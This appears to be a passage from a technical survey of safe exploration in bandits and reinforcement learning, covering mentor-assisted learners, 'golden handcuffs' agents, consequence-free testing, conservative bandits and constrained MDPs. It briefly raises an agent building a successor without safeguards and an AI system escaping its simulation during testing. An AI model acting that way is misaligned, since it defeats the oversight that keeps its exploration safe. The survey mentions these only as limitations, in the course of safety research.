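A change in the policy's reward for the same input is more dangerous. Suppose a car has committed 1,000 times in one bin at an average reward of 0.5, and then ice that its sensors don't detect lowers the reward to −1.5. The bin's average stays at or above zero for another 333 commits, which lose about 500 in total. Even then, the algorithm needs more evidence before it stops committing.

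## Asking a mentor, or testing where failure is harmless

Liaw and Plaut's learner can find out what happens on an unfamiliar input only by committing, so it always abstains beyond a certain distance from familiar inputs. It could learn more by asking a mentor who already knows the dangers, or by practising where its failures do no harm.

### Why the search for the best policy leads into traps

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study learners in a world without resets, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. They call a learner asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its current position. Even a robot stuck in a pit with no exit can meet this weak requirement, because nobody could do better from there.

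Such a learner must nevertheless keep trying everything. Suppose a robot passes an unmarked lever every day but pulls it only three times, with poor results. A second world is identical until the fourth pull, after which every reward is 1, the maximum. The robot's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops after three pulls in the second and misses the maximum reward every day. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any finite number of pulls, so the robot must never stop trying the lever.

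No finite number of pulls can show which of the two worlds is real, because the rewards could always begin with the next pull. In the hospital example, enough trials of treatment B would show this. The proof also covers plans of any length. It assumes that no course of action in the real world gives near-maximal rewards forever, since a robot that had found one could stop exploring.

If every pull carries the same small chance of destroying the robot, one of them eventually will. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, an asymptotically optimal learner will with probability 1 either cause the event or permanently lose any recognisable opportunity to cause it. If the event is the learner's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot that can no longer reach any dangerous state has lost much of its ability.

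A learner that maximises expected reward under a prior can avoid this fate, because it may decide to stop exploring. In one example, the first action always earns 0.5. The second earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never starts earning 1. At the start, trying the second action once raises the learner's expected value from 0.50 to 0.59. After a failed attempt in round 100, another attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the learner stops trying the second action. But this caution depends on the prior, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* notes that some priors would lead the same kind of learner into traps.

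Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that exploring with no violations requires a mentor who already commits none. He replies that a learner with a good model of the world can still explore safely by looking for things that it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he may not know whether he will like a new food, but he is quite confident that it won't kill him.

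Under this reply, the learner is no longer guaranteed to succeed in every computable environment. If it can dismiss the world where the fourth pull brings endless reward, it doesn't need to pull the lever again. SafeOpt already explores in roughly the way Shah describes when it measures a dose that it has certified as safe but whose benefit it doesn't yet know. The difficulty is getting a trustworthy model, just as people know which foods are safe largely because other people ate them first.

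### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' algorithm, Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step it either acts on its current beliefs or lets a mentor choose the action, and it consults the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior has finite uncertainty, so it eventually runs out of things to learn from the mentor. They prove that the probability of consulting the mentor goes to zero and that, in the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

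The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap with a reward of −30 forever. The mentor had the trap locations and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal algorithms, and it consulted the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test was easy because the mentor could steer around the traps. The guarantee also covers only the exploratory steps, so Mentee could still enter a trap if it wrongly predicted that the cell was safe.

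Cohen and colleagues say it would be better if the mentor could recognise every dangerous action and veto it. But they think that in complex environments a mentor may be unable to recognise the danger in some sequences of actions, and may avoid them only because they are too complicated and unfamiliar.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Mentee's guarantee is about the limit, and by then the learner may already have done irreparable harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* sets a stricter goal. In each round $t$, the learner sees an input $x_t$, such as a road scene, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is therefore the product

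$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Regret is the mentor's product on the same inputs minus the learner's.

A sum can hide the differences that matter here. The table compares three learners over 1,000 rounds.

| Payoffs | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 in every round | 999 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 998 rounds, 0.5 in two | 999 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 999 rounds, 0 in one | 999 | 0 |

A total shortfall of order $\sqrt{T}$ is good for an ordinary bandit but would be disastrous here. Over 10,000 rounds, it could mean a payoff of 0.99 in each round, which leaves a survival chance of about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. To survive, the learner needs its total shortfall to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

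The learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers, since a safe journey doesn't reveal whether the risk was one in a hundred or one in a million. To apply an answer to a new input, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, then

$$\left|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

Using the mentor's answer for a similar input therefore lowers the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries much the same cancer risk as a 3 mm spot. The assumption could fail if the risk jumped at 3 mm and distance were measured only by size.

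### How far a few questions can go

Local generalisation alone isn't enough. For any learner that asks the mentor about a shrinking share of inputs, there is a problem on which its expected regret approaches 1. On that problem, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next.

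Suppose a learner asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, with inputs spread evenly over 10,000 sections and $L = 1$. It asks nothing about at least 9,000 of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those. Because the sections are so narrow, a wrong action causes catastrophe with an average probability of only 0.000025. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is roughly 0.001%.

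The learner can do much better if it knows that the mentor follows a rule from a limited family. The VC dimension of a family is the largest number of inputs for which its rules can produce every combination of answers. The family of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than a certain distance" has VC dimension 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The family in the impossibility proof has VC dimension 10,000 in the example, and that number grows without limit as the run gets longer.

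The positive result requires that the family of rules has a finite VC dimension and that inputs don't cluster too heavily in any small region. An adversary may choose the inputs if the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. The learner limits the number of mistakes by asking the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and giving more weight to the rules that match the answers. To limit the harm from each mistake, it checks before acting whether the mentor chose the same action for a similar input in the past, and asks the mentor again if not.

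Plaut and colleagues later generalised the result to a range of learning methods. For one-dimensional inputs, their learner asks the mentor roughly $T^{3/4}$ random questions and treats two inputs as similar if they are within $1/\sqrt{T}$ of each other. The table gives the resulting bounds for $L = 1$ and VC dimension 1, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

| Rounds | Random questions | Mistakes | Largest loss per mistake | Total loss |
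|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32,000 | 330 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 1 billion | 5.6 million | 2,800 | 0.00003 | 0.09 |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 21,000 | 0.000001 | 0.02 |

Longer runs contain more mistakes, but the loss from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows. With a perfect mentor, the total loss is also an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, so that probability could still be as high as one third over a million rounds.

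More detailed inputs weaken the guarantee. With ten-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, the learner would ask roughly 530,000 random questions, and the bound on total loss would be about 7. That bound guarantees nothing, because the loss is a probability and can't exceed 1.

The learner also inherits the mentor's faults and has no way to detect them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* suggests that it may be better to avoid applications that lack an almost perfectly safe mentor.

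### When a mistake changes everything that follows

The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same inputs, so a learner that drove into a ditch would be compared with a mentor in the same ditch. In Plaut and colleagues' extension, the mentor starts where the learner starts but follows a separate path. The learner must earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. Nobody resets it after a mistake, it can't return from some states, and it may never see the same state twice.

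They prove that any learner with a strong enough guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, with no change to the algorithm. The learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and the guarantee must hold at once for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. For the proof, they choose payoffs that reflect where each action is likely to lead. If the learner's loss on these payoffs is low, it stays close to the states that the mentor would visit. They then separately bound what it loses by acting worse than the mentor within those states.

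In one dimension, regret grows like $T^{3/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Regret goes to zero in the catastrophe model but not here, because even a small chance of leaving the mentor's path puts all the remaining reward at risk. A learner with a 2% chance of getting stuck early on could expect to lose about 2% of the total reward.

This learner only aims to match the mentor. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which a learner can eventually earn the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires a finite number of states and possible worlds, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

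### Golden handcuffs

Plaut and colleagues' learner needs a measure of distance to recognise an unfamiliar situation. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* instead becomes cautious because of its beliefs about rewards. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it believes they could fall as low as $-L$. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore treats a novel plan as risking a large loss for little possible gain.

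Suppose $L$ is 1,000 and the agent's routine is worth 0.8 per step. A novel plan would earn 1 per step if it worked, but the agent sees a 0.1% chance that it would earn −1,000 per step forever. The plan is worth 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 1,000 = −0.001 per step, so the agent keeps to its routine. If the agent believed the worst possible reward was 0, the plan would be worth 0.999 per step and the agent would choose it.

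Sometimes even the best available plan looks bad. If its predicted value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random so that the agent can learn from them. At step $t$, a takeover begins with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts for

$$H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$

steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight on each step's reward relative to the one before.

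The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding any it almost never consults. For any $\epsilon > 0$, the agent's prospects may be at least $\epsilon$ worse than that mentor's at some steps, but the expected number of such steps among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, so their share goes to zero. The share of steps in which a mentor acts also goes to zero.

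The second share falls slowly if the agent gives distant rewards a lot of weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a random takeover around step one million lasts about 230 steps, and the agent acts for only about 99 steps between takeovers. Mentors would therefore be in charge about 70% of the time, falling to about 4% by step one trillion.

The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a computer program can recognise from the record of actions and results. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program. There is a constant $C$, the same for every event, such that if

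$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C},$$

the agent's own plans never trigger $E$ until a mentor has done so.

The proof mirrors the lever argument. For any event that hasn't happened yet, the agent considers a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever, so no evidence so far counts against that world. The shorter the program that recognises the event, the more prior probability the agent assigns to this world. If $L$ is large enough, this possibility alone brings the predicted value down to −1.

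Only events with short descriptions get this protection at a reasonable price. An event that takes 20 bits to recognise requires $L$ to be at least about a million times $2^C$, and one that takes 100 bits requires about $10^{30}$ times $2^C$. A larger $L$ also makes the agent call on its mentors more readily. The expected number of steps on which a low predicted value triggers a takeover is at most

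$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the prior probability of the true world. With $L$ at one million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, this limit is about 7 billion steps.

Protection also weakens once a mentor has triggered the event, since the agent then has evidence about what follows. The agent treats good and bad novelty alike, so if curing a disease required something that no mentor could do, the rule that prevents disasters could also prevent the cure. The paper lists two further problems: nobody could compute the agent's beliefs exactly, and the agent might build a successor without these safeguards, which a mentor might be unable to stop. It reports no experiments.

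### Testing with no consequences

A learner may not need a mentor in its live rounds if it can make its mistakes beforehand. An earlier bandit model, based on an idea from the AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, takes this approach. Each arm is a complete policy, such as a program for driving a car. During a test phase, the learner may choose catastrophic arms and see the results, because its choices are either simulated or evaluated by people without being carried out. It must then pick one arm for real use.

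The score of arm $i$ on input $x$ is

$$M(x,i) = R(x,i) - \frac{C(x,i)}{\tau},$$

where $R$ is a reward of at most $b$, $C$ is the risk of catastrophe and $\tau$ is the risk tolerance. With $\tau = 0.001$, a certain catastrophe costs 1,000. The learner wants an arm whose average score is within $\epsilon$ of the best, with probability at least $1-\delta$. If it tests $K$ arms on ordinary inputs, the standard bound on the number of tests is of order

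$$\frac{K\,(b + 1/\tau)^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} .$$

This number is enormous when disasters are rare, because most ordinary inputs provide no information about them. The learner can instead sample more of the inputs that it predicts may cause failures, then correct for oversampling them. Suppose icy bends make up one in 10,000 real inputs but one in ten tests. Each failure on an icy bend is then weighted by a thousandth, so a penalty of 1,000 counts as 1.

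The learner also caps the penalty at $a(\epsilon + b)$. Here $a$ measures the quality of its guess about where failures lie: the guess must give every input at least $1/a$ of its true share of each arm's failures. The bound becomes

$$\frac{K\,(b + a(\epsilon + b))^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} .$$

For $\tau = 0.001$, $b = 1$, $a = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the two bounds are as follows, ignoring constants.

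| Test inputs | Range of scores | Tests per arm, before the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ | All tests for 10 arms and $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,001 | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Suspected failures, with the cap | 3.2 | 1,024 | 31,000 |

The cap doesn't cause a dangerous arm to be accepted. The model assumes that at least one arm has no risk, so the best average score is at least 0. Since rewards are at most 1, an arm within 0.1 of the best must have an average penalty below 1.1. The cap of 2.2 is high enough not to change such an arm's average score.

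The ratio of nearly 100,000 between the two bounds overstates the benefit of aimed testing, because the first bound is for a general method that doesn't use the fact that a risk-free arm exists. A learner willing to discard any arm after a single failure could test each arm about 30,000 times. If no test failed, this would show with 95% confidence that the arm's risk is below 0.0001, which keeps its average penalty below 0.1. The aimed method needs about 3,000 tests per arm, roughly a tenth as many. Unlike the simpler test, it can also keep an arm with a very small risk and a high reward.

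Aimed testing also depends on the guess about where failures lie. If the guess gives some inputs only a hundredth of their true share of failures, $a$ rises to 100 and the number of tests per arm rises from 1,024 to about 1.2 million, again before the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$. If the guess leaves out low sun, a car that crashes only when the sun is low will pass every test. The guess must be good enough for every arm, including those whose failures nobody has imagined, and the learner must also know how often each input occurs in real use.

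A second version of the model drops the separate test phase and lets an adversary choose the rewards and risks in each round. After choosing an arm, the learner flips a biased coin to decide whether the round is a test. A test has no consequences and earns nothing. Otherwise the choice takes effect, but the learner doesn't see the result. Riskier choices need a higher chance of a test. With a risk tolerance of 0.001 and settings suited to a million rounds, an arm with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe would need a test at least half the time, and one with a 1% risk would need a test every time.

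The number of tests and the regret both grow like $T^{5/6}$, which is 100,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Neither bound depends on the risk tolerance. But the learner needs an estimate of each choice's risk that is never too low, and the total overestimate must be small. Such estimates would probably require a lot of labelled data.

Both versions assume that a failed test harms nobody, which would be false if an AI system could escape its simulation. If each test had a one in a million chance of causing real harm, the 31,000 aimed tests would carry a 3% chance of at least one accident, and 3 billion ordinary tests would cause about 3,000. Each aimed test may also be more dangerous than an ordinary one, because it puts the system in a situation where it is most likely to fail.

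## Limits on total loss or total cost

A company can often survive a bad day if its total income holds up. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a manager who wants to test new website content but must not let total earnings fall more than 10% below what the current content would have earned. Because the constraint is cumulative, the learner may play a bad arm if its other choices have done well enough to cover the loss.

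Write $\mu_0$ for the mean reward of the known-safe baseline arm and $\alpha$ for the fraction of it that the learner may give up. The constraint is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\, t \qquad \text{for every round } t .$$

### Earning credit and spending it

The learner's credit is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, and it must never fall below zero. Playing the baseline once adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the credit, the amount by which $\mu_0$ exceeds the floor of $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$.

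Suppose the hospital applies its threshold of 0.50 to the average recovery rate of all patients so far. Treatment A has a known rate of 0.60, so $\alpha$ is one sixth.

| Treatment | Recovery rate | Change in credit per patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Untried, at worst | 0 | −0.50 |

Once five patients have received A, the sixth can receive the untried treatment B, because the total loss would stay within the limit even if B cured nobody.

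Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the arm with the highest upper confidence bound, as UCB1 does. It then calculates the lowest credit it could plausibly have after playing that arm. If this is at least zero, it plays the arm. Otherwise, it plays the baseline.

For example, suppose 200 patients have received A, and 35 of 50 patients on B have recovered. B's lower confidence bound is 0.508, so the hospital's credit is at least 200 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.008 = 20.4. The hospital can try C, which would lower this figure to 19.9 at worst.

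### What the constraint costs

Testing B uses up only a limited amount of credit. If B's observed recovery rate is 0.75, the simple Hoeffding lower bound on its contribution after $n$ patients is about $0.25n - 1.36\sqrt{n}$. This bound falls to −1.8 after seven or eight patients and becomes positive after 30. The credit from about 19 patients on A can cover the shortfall, and B then adds credit of its own.

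C never earns credit, but the learner eventually stops choosing it. By the reasoning in Wu and colleagues' proof, about 60 patients would receive C, using up about 17 units of credit. Earning that credit takes 166 patients on A. Each patient on A means 0.15 fewer recoveries than on B, so the constraint adds about 28 recoveries to regret in total. The guarantee needs wider confidence bounds, which make all these figures about 6.6 times larger, so a trial of 1,000 patients could end before the learner stopped choosing C.

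The general bound on regret, for $K$ alternatives to the baseline, is of order

$$\sqrt{KTL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows at most logarithmically with $T$. The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and the second is the price of the constraint. As in the models with a cap on each round, the slack is in the denominator.

A simpler method would play the baseline until it had enough credit to cover everything an ordinary algorithm might lose, and then run that algorithm without further checks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a million patients and two alternatives, this method would first give A to about 14,000 patients, while the second term above would be only 20.

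Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on their bound in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors, even if the constraint applies only to the final total. In practice, though, a learner that has to satisfy the constraint only at the end can explore early and recover later. One such algorithm had low regret in their simulations but broke the constraint in early rounds.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* extends the model to problems in which each round brings new information, such as a customer's profile. Its algorithm, CLUCB, checks whether its total reward would meet the constraint under the least favourable reward vector in the confidence ellipsoid. The number of rounds in which it plays the baseline has an upper bound that doesn't depend on $T$. In simulations with 100 arms, CLUCB never broke the constraint, while the same algorithm without the check broke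 it in many of the first 1,000 rounds. A second version works when the baseline's reward is unknown and has the same rate of regret.

Under a limit on total loss, good results in one group can offset risks to another. If 900 adults receive A and 100 children receive a treatment that cures none of them, the average recovery rate is still 0.54. The constraint does not prevent a learner from exploring mainly on a minority.

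The constraint also applies to expected rewards, and the rewards the learner actually receives may be lower. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards received, and recommends this for health care and investment. It assumes a baseline with a constant, known reward. Treatment A doesn't meet this assumption because it fails 40% of patients, so the hospital could break the constraint by giving it to the first patient.

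### Safe in every round or only in total

A learner that meets a reward floor in every round also meets the cumulative constraint with the same floor. Lin and Moothedath require each round's expected reward to be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's reward in that round. Summing these inequalities over the first $t$ rounds gives the cumulative constraint, which is why SEGE could satisfy both constraints in its simulation. A lower per-round floor isn't enough, because a floor of 0.45 in every round wouldn't guarantee an average of 0.50.

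The converse is false. Giving A to 80 patients and then C to 20, the mix from the earlier example, keeps the average above 0.50 throughout but includes 20 violations. More credit allows worse runs. After 500 patients on A, the hospital has 50 units of credit, enough to give the next 100 patients a treatment that cures nobody.

A limit on total loss can allow earlier gains to offset later losses. This may not matter for a website's revenue, since money earned in March can pay a bill in April. But earlier patients' recoveries don't help a later patient who gets a useless treatment.

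### When an adversary sets the rewards

The results so far assume that each arm's mean reward stays the same. In an adversarial bandit, rewards can change in any way from round to round, and regret compares the learner with the arm that did best over the whole run. Wu and colleagues also give an algorithm for this case, assuming the baseline's reward is fixed. The extra regret from the constraint rises to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could reduce it.

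A stricter goal is to keep the total loss relative to the baseline nearly constant, however long the run. The hospital's constraint allows 0.10 fewer recoveries per patient than the baseline, or 100,000 fewer over a million patients, while the stricter goal would allow only a handful fewer in total.

*Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) starts from Tor Lattimore's result that, when the baseline is a single arm, a learner with constant regret against that arm must have regret proportional to $T$ against some other arm. The learner must play the baseline almost all the time to keep its regret against it constant, so it can't notice when another arm becomes better.

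Following earlier work by Müller and others, Hu and colleagues use a baseline that plays every arm with probability at least $\delta$. Their algorithm mixes this baseline with an exploring algorithm. Suppose the exploring algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000. The learner first follows it with probability 0.001, so its expected loss relative to the baseline is at most 1. It doubles this probability only after there is evidence that the exploring algorithm has beaten the baseline by 1,000, which means the mixture has gained about 1. The next phase risks losing 2, so at worst the learner ends up 1 behind. Each further doubling works the same way, and after ten the learner can follow the exploring algorithm all the time.

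Late results make this harder, because the missing data may hide losses. The learner therefore demands stronger evidence before each doubling when delays are long. If $D$ is the sum of all delays, regret against the best arm is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{\delta}}$$

up to logarithms, while regret against the baseline is of order $\log D$. With a million rounds, $\delta = 0.01$ and no delays, the first figure is about 10,000, ignoring constants. If every result arrives 100 rounds late, it is about 110,000. Hu and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithms, these rates are the best possible.

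The requirement on the baseline is a serious limitation when some arms are dangerous. With $\delta = 0.01$, the hospital's "safe" baseline would have to give C to at least one patient in a hundred. A smaller $\delta$ would expose fewer patients but increase the regret. The method is better suited to a baseline that already varies its choices, such as a website that shows every design to some visitors.

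The learner doesn't need such a baseline if it sees what every option would have earned. An investor, for example, can look up the returns on shares that he didn't buy. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026), by the same three researchers, shows that regret against the baseline can then stay at order $\log^2 T$, while regret against the best option is within logarithmic factors of the usual rate. The large extra regret from baseline safety in bandits therefore comes from having to try an arm to learn about it.

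### Constrained Markov decision processes

The second main family limits total cost. In one version for bandits, which Pacchiano and colleagues call the knapsack bandit, the learner has a fixed budget. Each pull uses a random amount of it, and the run ends when the budget is gone.

In reinforcement learning, the standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. As with the rover, the learner moves between states, and its action affects which state comes next. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward that the learner collects, and the cost return is the total cost. The aim is to solve

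$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le \tau ,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $c$ the cost and $\tau$ the cap. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight, which can hide harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Some versions avoid this by using episodes of fixed length with no discounting.

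A problem with one state and two arms shows how this constraint differs from a cap on each action. The safe arm has a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0, and the lucrative arm has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The average cost may not exceed 0.1.

If the learner plays the lucrative arm with probability $p$, its average reward is $0.5 + 0.5p$ and its average cost is $p$. The best policy sets $p = 0.1$ and earns 0.55. If the cap of 0.1 applied to each action's expected cost, the learner could not play the lucrative arm, and the best policy would earn 0.5.

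A cap on the mean cost of each round's lottery, as in Pacchiano and colleagues' model, would also permit $p = 0.1$. A cap on the average cost over 1,000 rounds would let the learner play the lucrative arm 100 times in a row and then the safe arm 900 times, but the per-round cap would not.

### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a price. It subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for each unit of cost, and adjusts $\lambda$ until the policy that earns most after paying this price also meets the cap. In the example, the Lagrangian is

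$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda) = 0.5 + 0.5p + \lambda(0.1 - p).$$

The learner chooses $p$ to maximize this, and the method chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimize it. The learner always plays the lucrative arm when $\lambda$ is below 0.5 and always plays the safe arm when $\lambda$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the two arms are equally good, and $\mathcal{L}$ equals 0.55 for every $p$. So 0.5 is the right value of $\lambda$, but it doesn't by itself determine that the learner should play the lucrative arm a tenth of the time.

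In practice, the method starts with some value of $\lambda$ and adjusts it after each round. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, and after each round the method adds 0.1 times the difference between that round's cost and the cap. For simplicity, assume the learner knows both arms' rewards and costs and plays the safe arm if they tie.

| Rounds | Price at the start | Arm played | Price at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
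| 1–6 | 0 | lucrative | 0.54 |
| 7–11 | 0.54 | safe | 0.49 |
| 12 | 0.49 | lucrative | 0.58 |
| 13–21 | 0.58 | safe | 0.49 |

From round 12, the pattern repeats every ten rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the learner has played the lucrative arm 105 times, while the cap allows 100. Corrections a tenth as large would lead it to play the lucrative arm for the first 56 rounds, and about 150 times in all. Larger corrections bring the total under control sooner, but they can make the policy swing back and forth when the cost estimates are noisy.

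A learner could avoid the early excess here if it knew only that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the safe arm has zero cost. It could then play the lucrative arm with probability 0.1 from the first round. The Lagrangian method reacts to costs after they occur and doesn't use this kind of knowledge.

Constrained policy optimisation, which Joshua Achiam and others introduced in 2017, limits each update to a small change in the policy so that it can approximate how the change will affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to meet the cap. If no small change can meet the cap, it reduces the cost instead.

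Suppose each update in the example can change $p$ by at most 0.05. A learner starting at $p = 0$ reaches 0.1 in two updates without exceeding the cap. A learner starting at 0.5 needs eight updates to come down to 0.1 and exceeds the cap until then. With a neural network, the approximations also introduce errors, so each new policy is only guaranteed to come close to meeting the cap.

### Safe at the end or safe while learning

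The optimisation problem above defines which policies are acceptable but doesn't limit what the learner does while looking for one. In the example, a learner could play the lucrative arm 10,000 times during training and then settle on $p = 0.1$, which meets the cap exactly. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2016 that safe reinforcement learning research had used constraints on return to restrict the acceptable policies but, as far as they knew, had not studied how to maintain those constraints during learning.

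The standard Lagrangian method is designed to produce a policy that meets the cap by the end of training, while constrained policy optimisation is designed to meet it approximately at every update. Safety Gym, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2019, reports both the trained policy's average cost per episode and the average cost per step over all of training. The first is weak evidence of safe exploration because it excludes costs incurred earlier in training.

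Even a measure that covers training can miss violations. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) adds up the amount by which each episode's policy breaks the constraint and subtracts the margin by which other episodes' policies meet it. A learner that set $p$ to 0.2 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest would score zero on this measure, although half its policies exceeded the cap. Zuo and Stradi's comparison of algorithms, in the work described below, counts only the excesses.

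### When nobody has written down the cap

Zuo and He mainly study learning with unknown safety thresholds. They give the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. Their algorithm, SPOT, receives a noisy sample of the threshold each time it visits a state and takes an action. It averages the recent samples and uses that average in a Lagrangian method.

The average covers a growing window, such as the latest half of all episodes. A window of fixed length would throw away useful data, and an average over the whole run would respond slowly if the threshold changed. After $N$ samples for one state and action, the error in the estimate is, with high probability, at most

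$$\sqrt{\frac{4H^2 \ln(mSAHT/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $m$ the number of constraints, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes.

In the two-armed example with a million rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, estimating the cap to within 0.1 takes about 7,000 samples, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 700,000. After 7,000 samples, the learner might know only that the cap lies between 0 and 0.2. A pessimistic learner would assume 0 and never play the lucrative arm, while an optimistic one would assume 0.2 and play it a fifth of the time, twice as often as the true cap allows. SPOT can work with either assumption.

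Zuo and He prove that regret and total violation over $T$ episodes both grow like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same rate as when the threshold is known. Over a million episodes, each would be about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

SPOT depends on observing the threshold. Road signs give a car the speed limit, but patients' results don't show a hospital how much liver damage is acceptable, so someone has to judge that.

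Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, infer the judgement from people's answers. People compare pairs of recorded trajectories, such as two car journeys, and label each one safe or unsafe. The learner fits a cost function $\hat C$ to these answers, using zero as the cap. A common way to do this, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer journey 1 to journey 2 with probability

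$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat C_1 - \hat C_2}} .$$

Li and colleagues point out that such a model can rank every journey correctly and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the average cost is capped at 1, nine journeys in ten cost nothing, and the tenth, a crash, costs 20. The average cost is then 2, which is over the cap. Relative to the cap, the true costs are −1 for each safe journey and +19 for the crash.

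| Fitted cost of each safe journey | Fitted cost of the crash | Average | Does the policy appear to meet the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −0.6 | yes |
| −1 | 8 | −0.1 | yes |
| −1 | 13 | 0.4 | no |

All three rows rank and label the journeys correctly. The labels show that the crash was unsafe but not how much worse it was than a minor breach. This kind of problem commonly has rare but very large costs because one failure often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble.

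Their remedy is to train the model to give unsafe trajectories a cost well above the cap. A margin that raises the crash's fitted cost by 5 moves the model from the first row to the second, where it still misses the danger, while one that raises the cost by 10 moves it to the third row, where it detects the danger. Li and colleagues prove that a margin raises the fitted cost of unsafe trajectories, but this doesn't guarantee that the average will be right, so the result depends on choosing a suitable margin. The labelled data must also include unsafe trajectories, which have to come from past accidents or simulations.

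### The price of meeting the cap in every episode

Some learners must meet the cap from the first episode. In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) determine how much regret this requirement adds. The cap applies to the expected cost of the learner's policy in each episode, so the actual cost of an episode can still exceed it. Rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes, while costs come from a fixed, unknown distribution.

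The learner starts with a policy that it knows to be safe by a margin $d$. The largest margin that any policy could have is $\rho$, which the learner doesn't know. Zuo and Stradi prove that any algorithm that meets the cap in all $T$ episodes with high probability will, on some problem, have regret of at least order

$$\frac{\sqrt{T}}{\rho} + \frac{1}{d\rho} .$$

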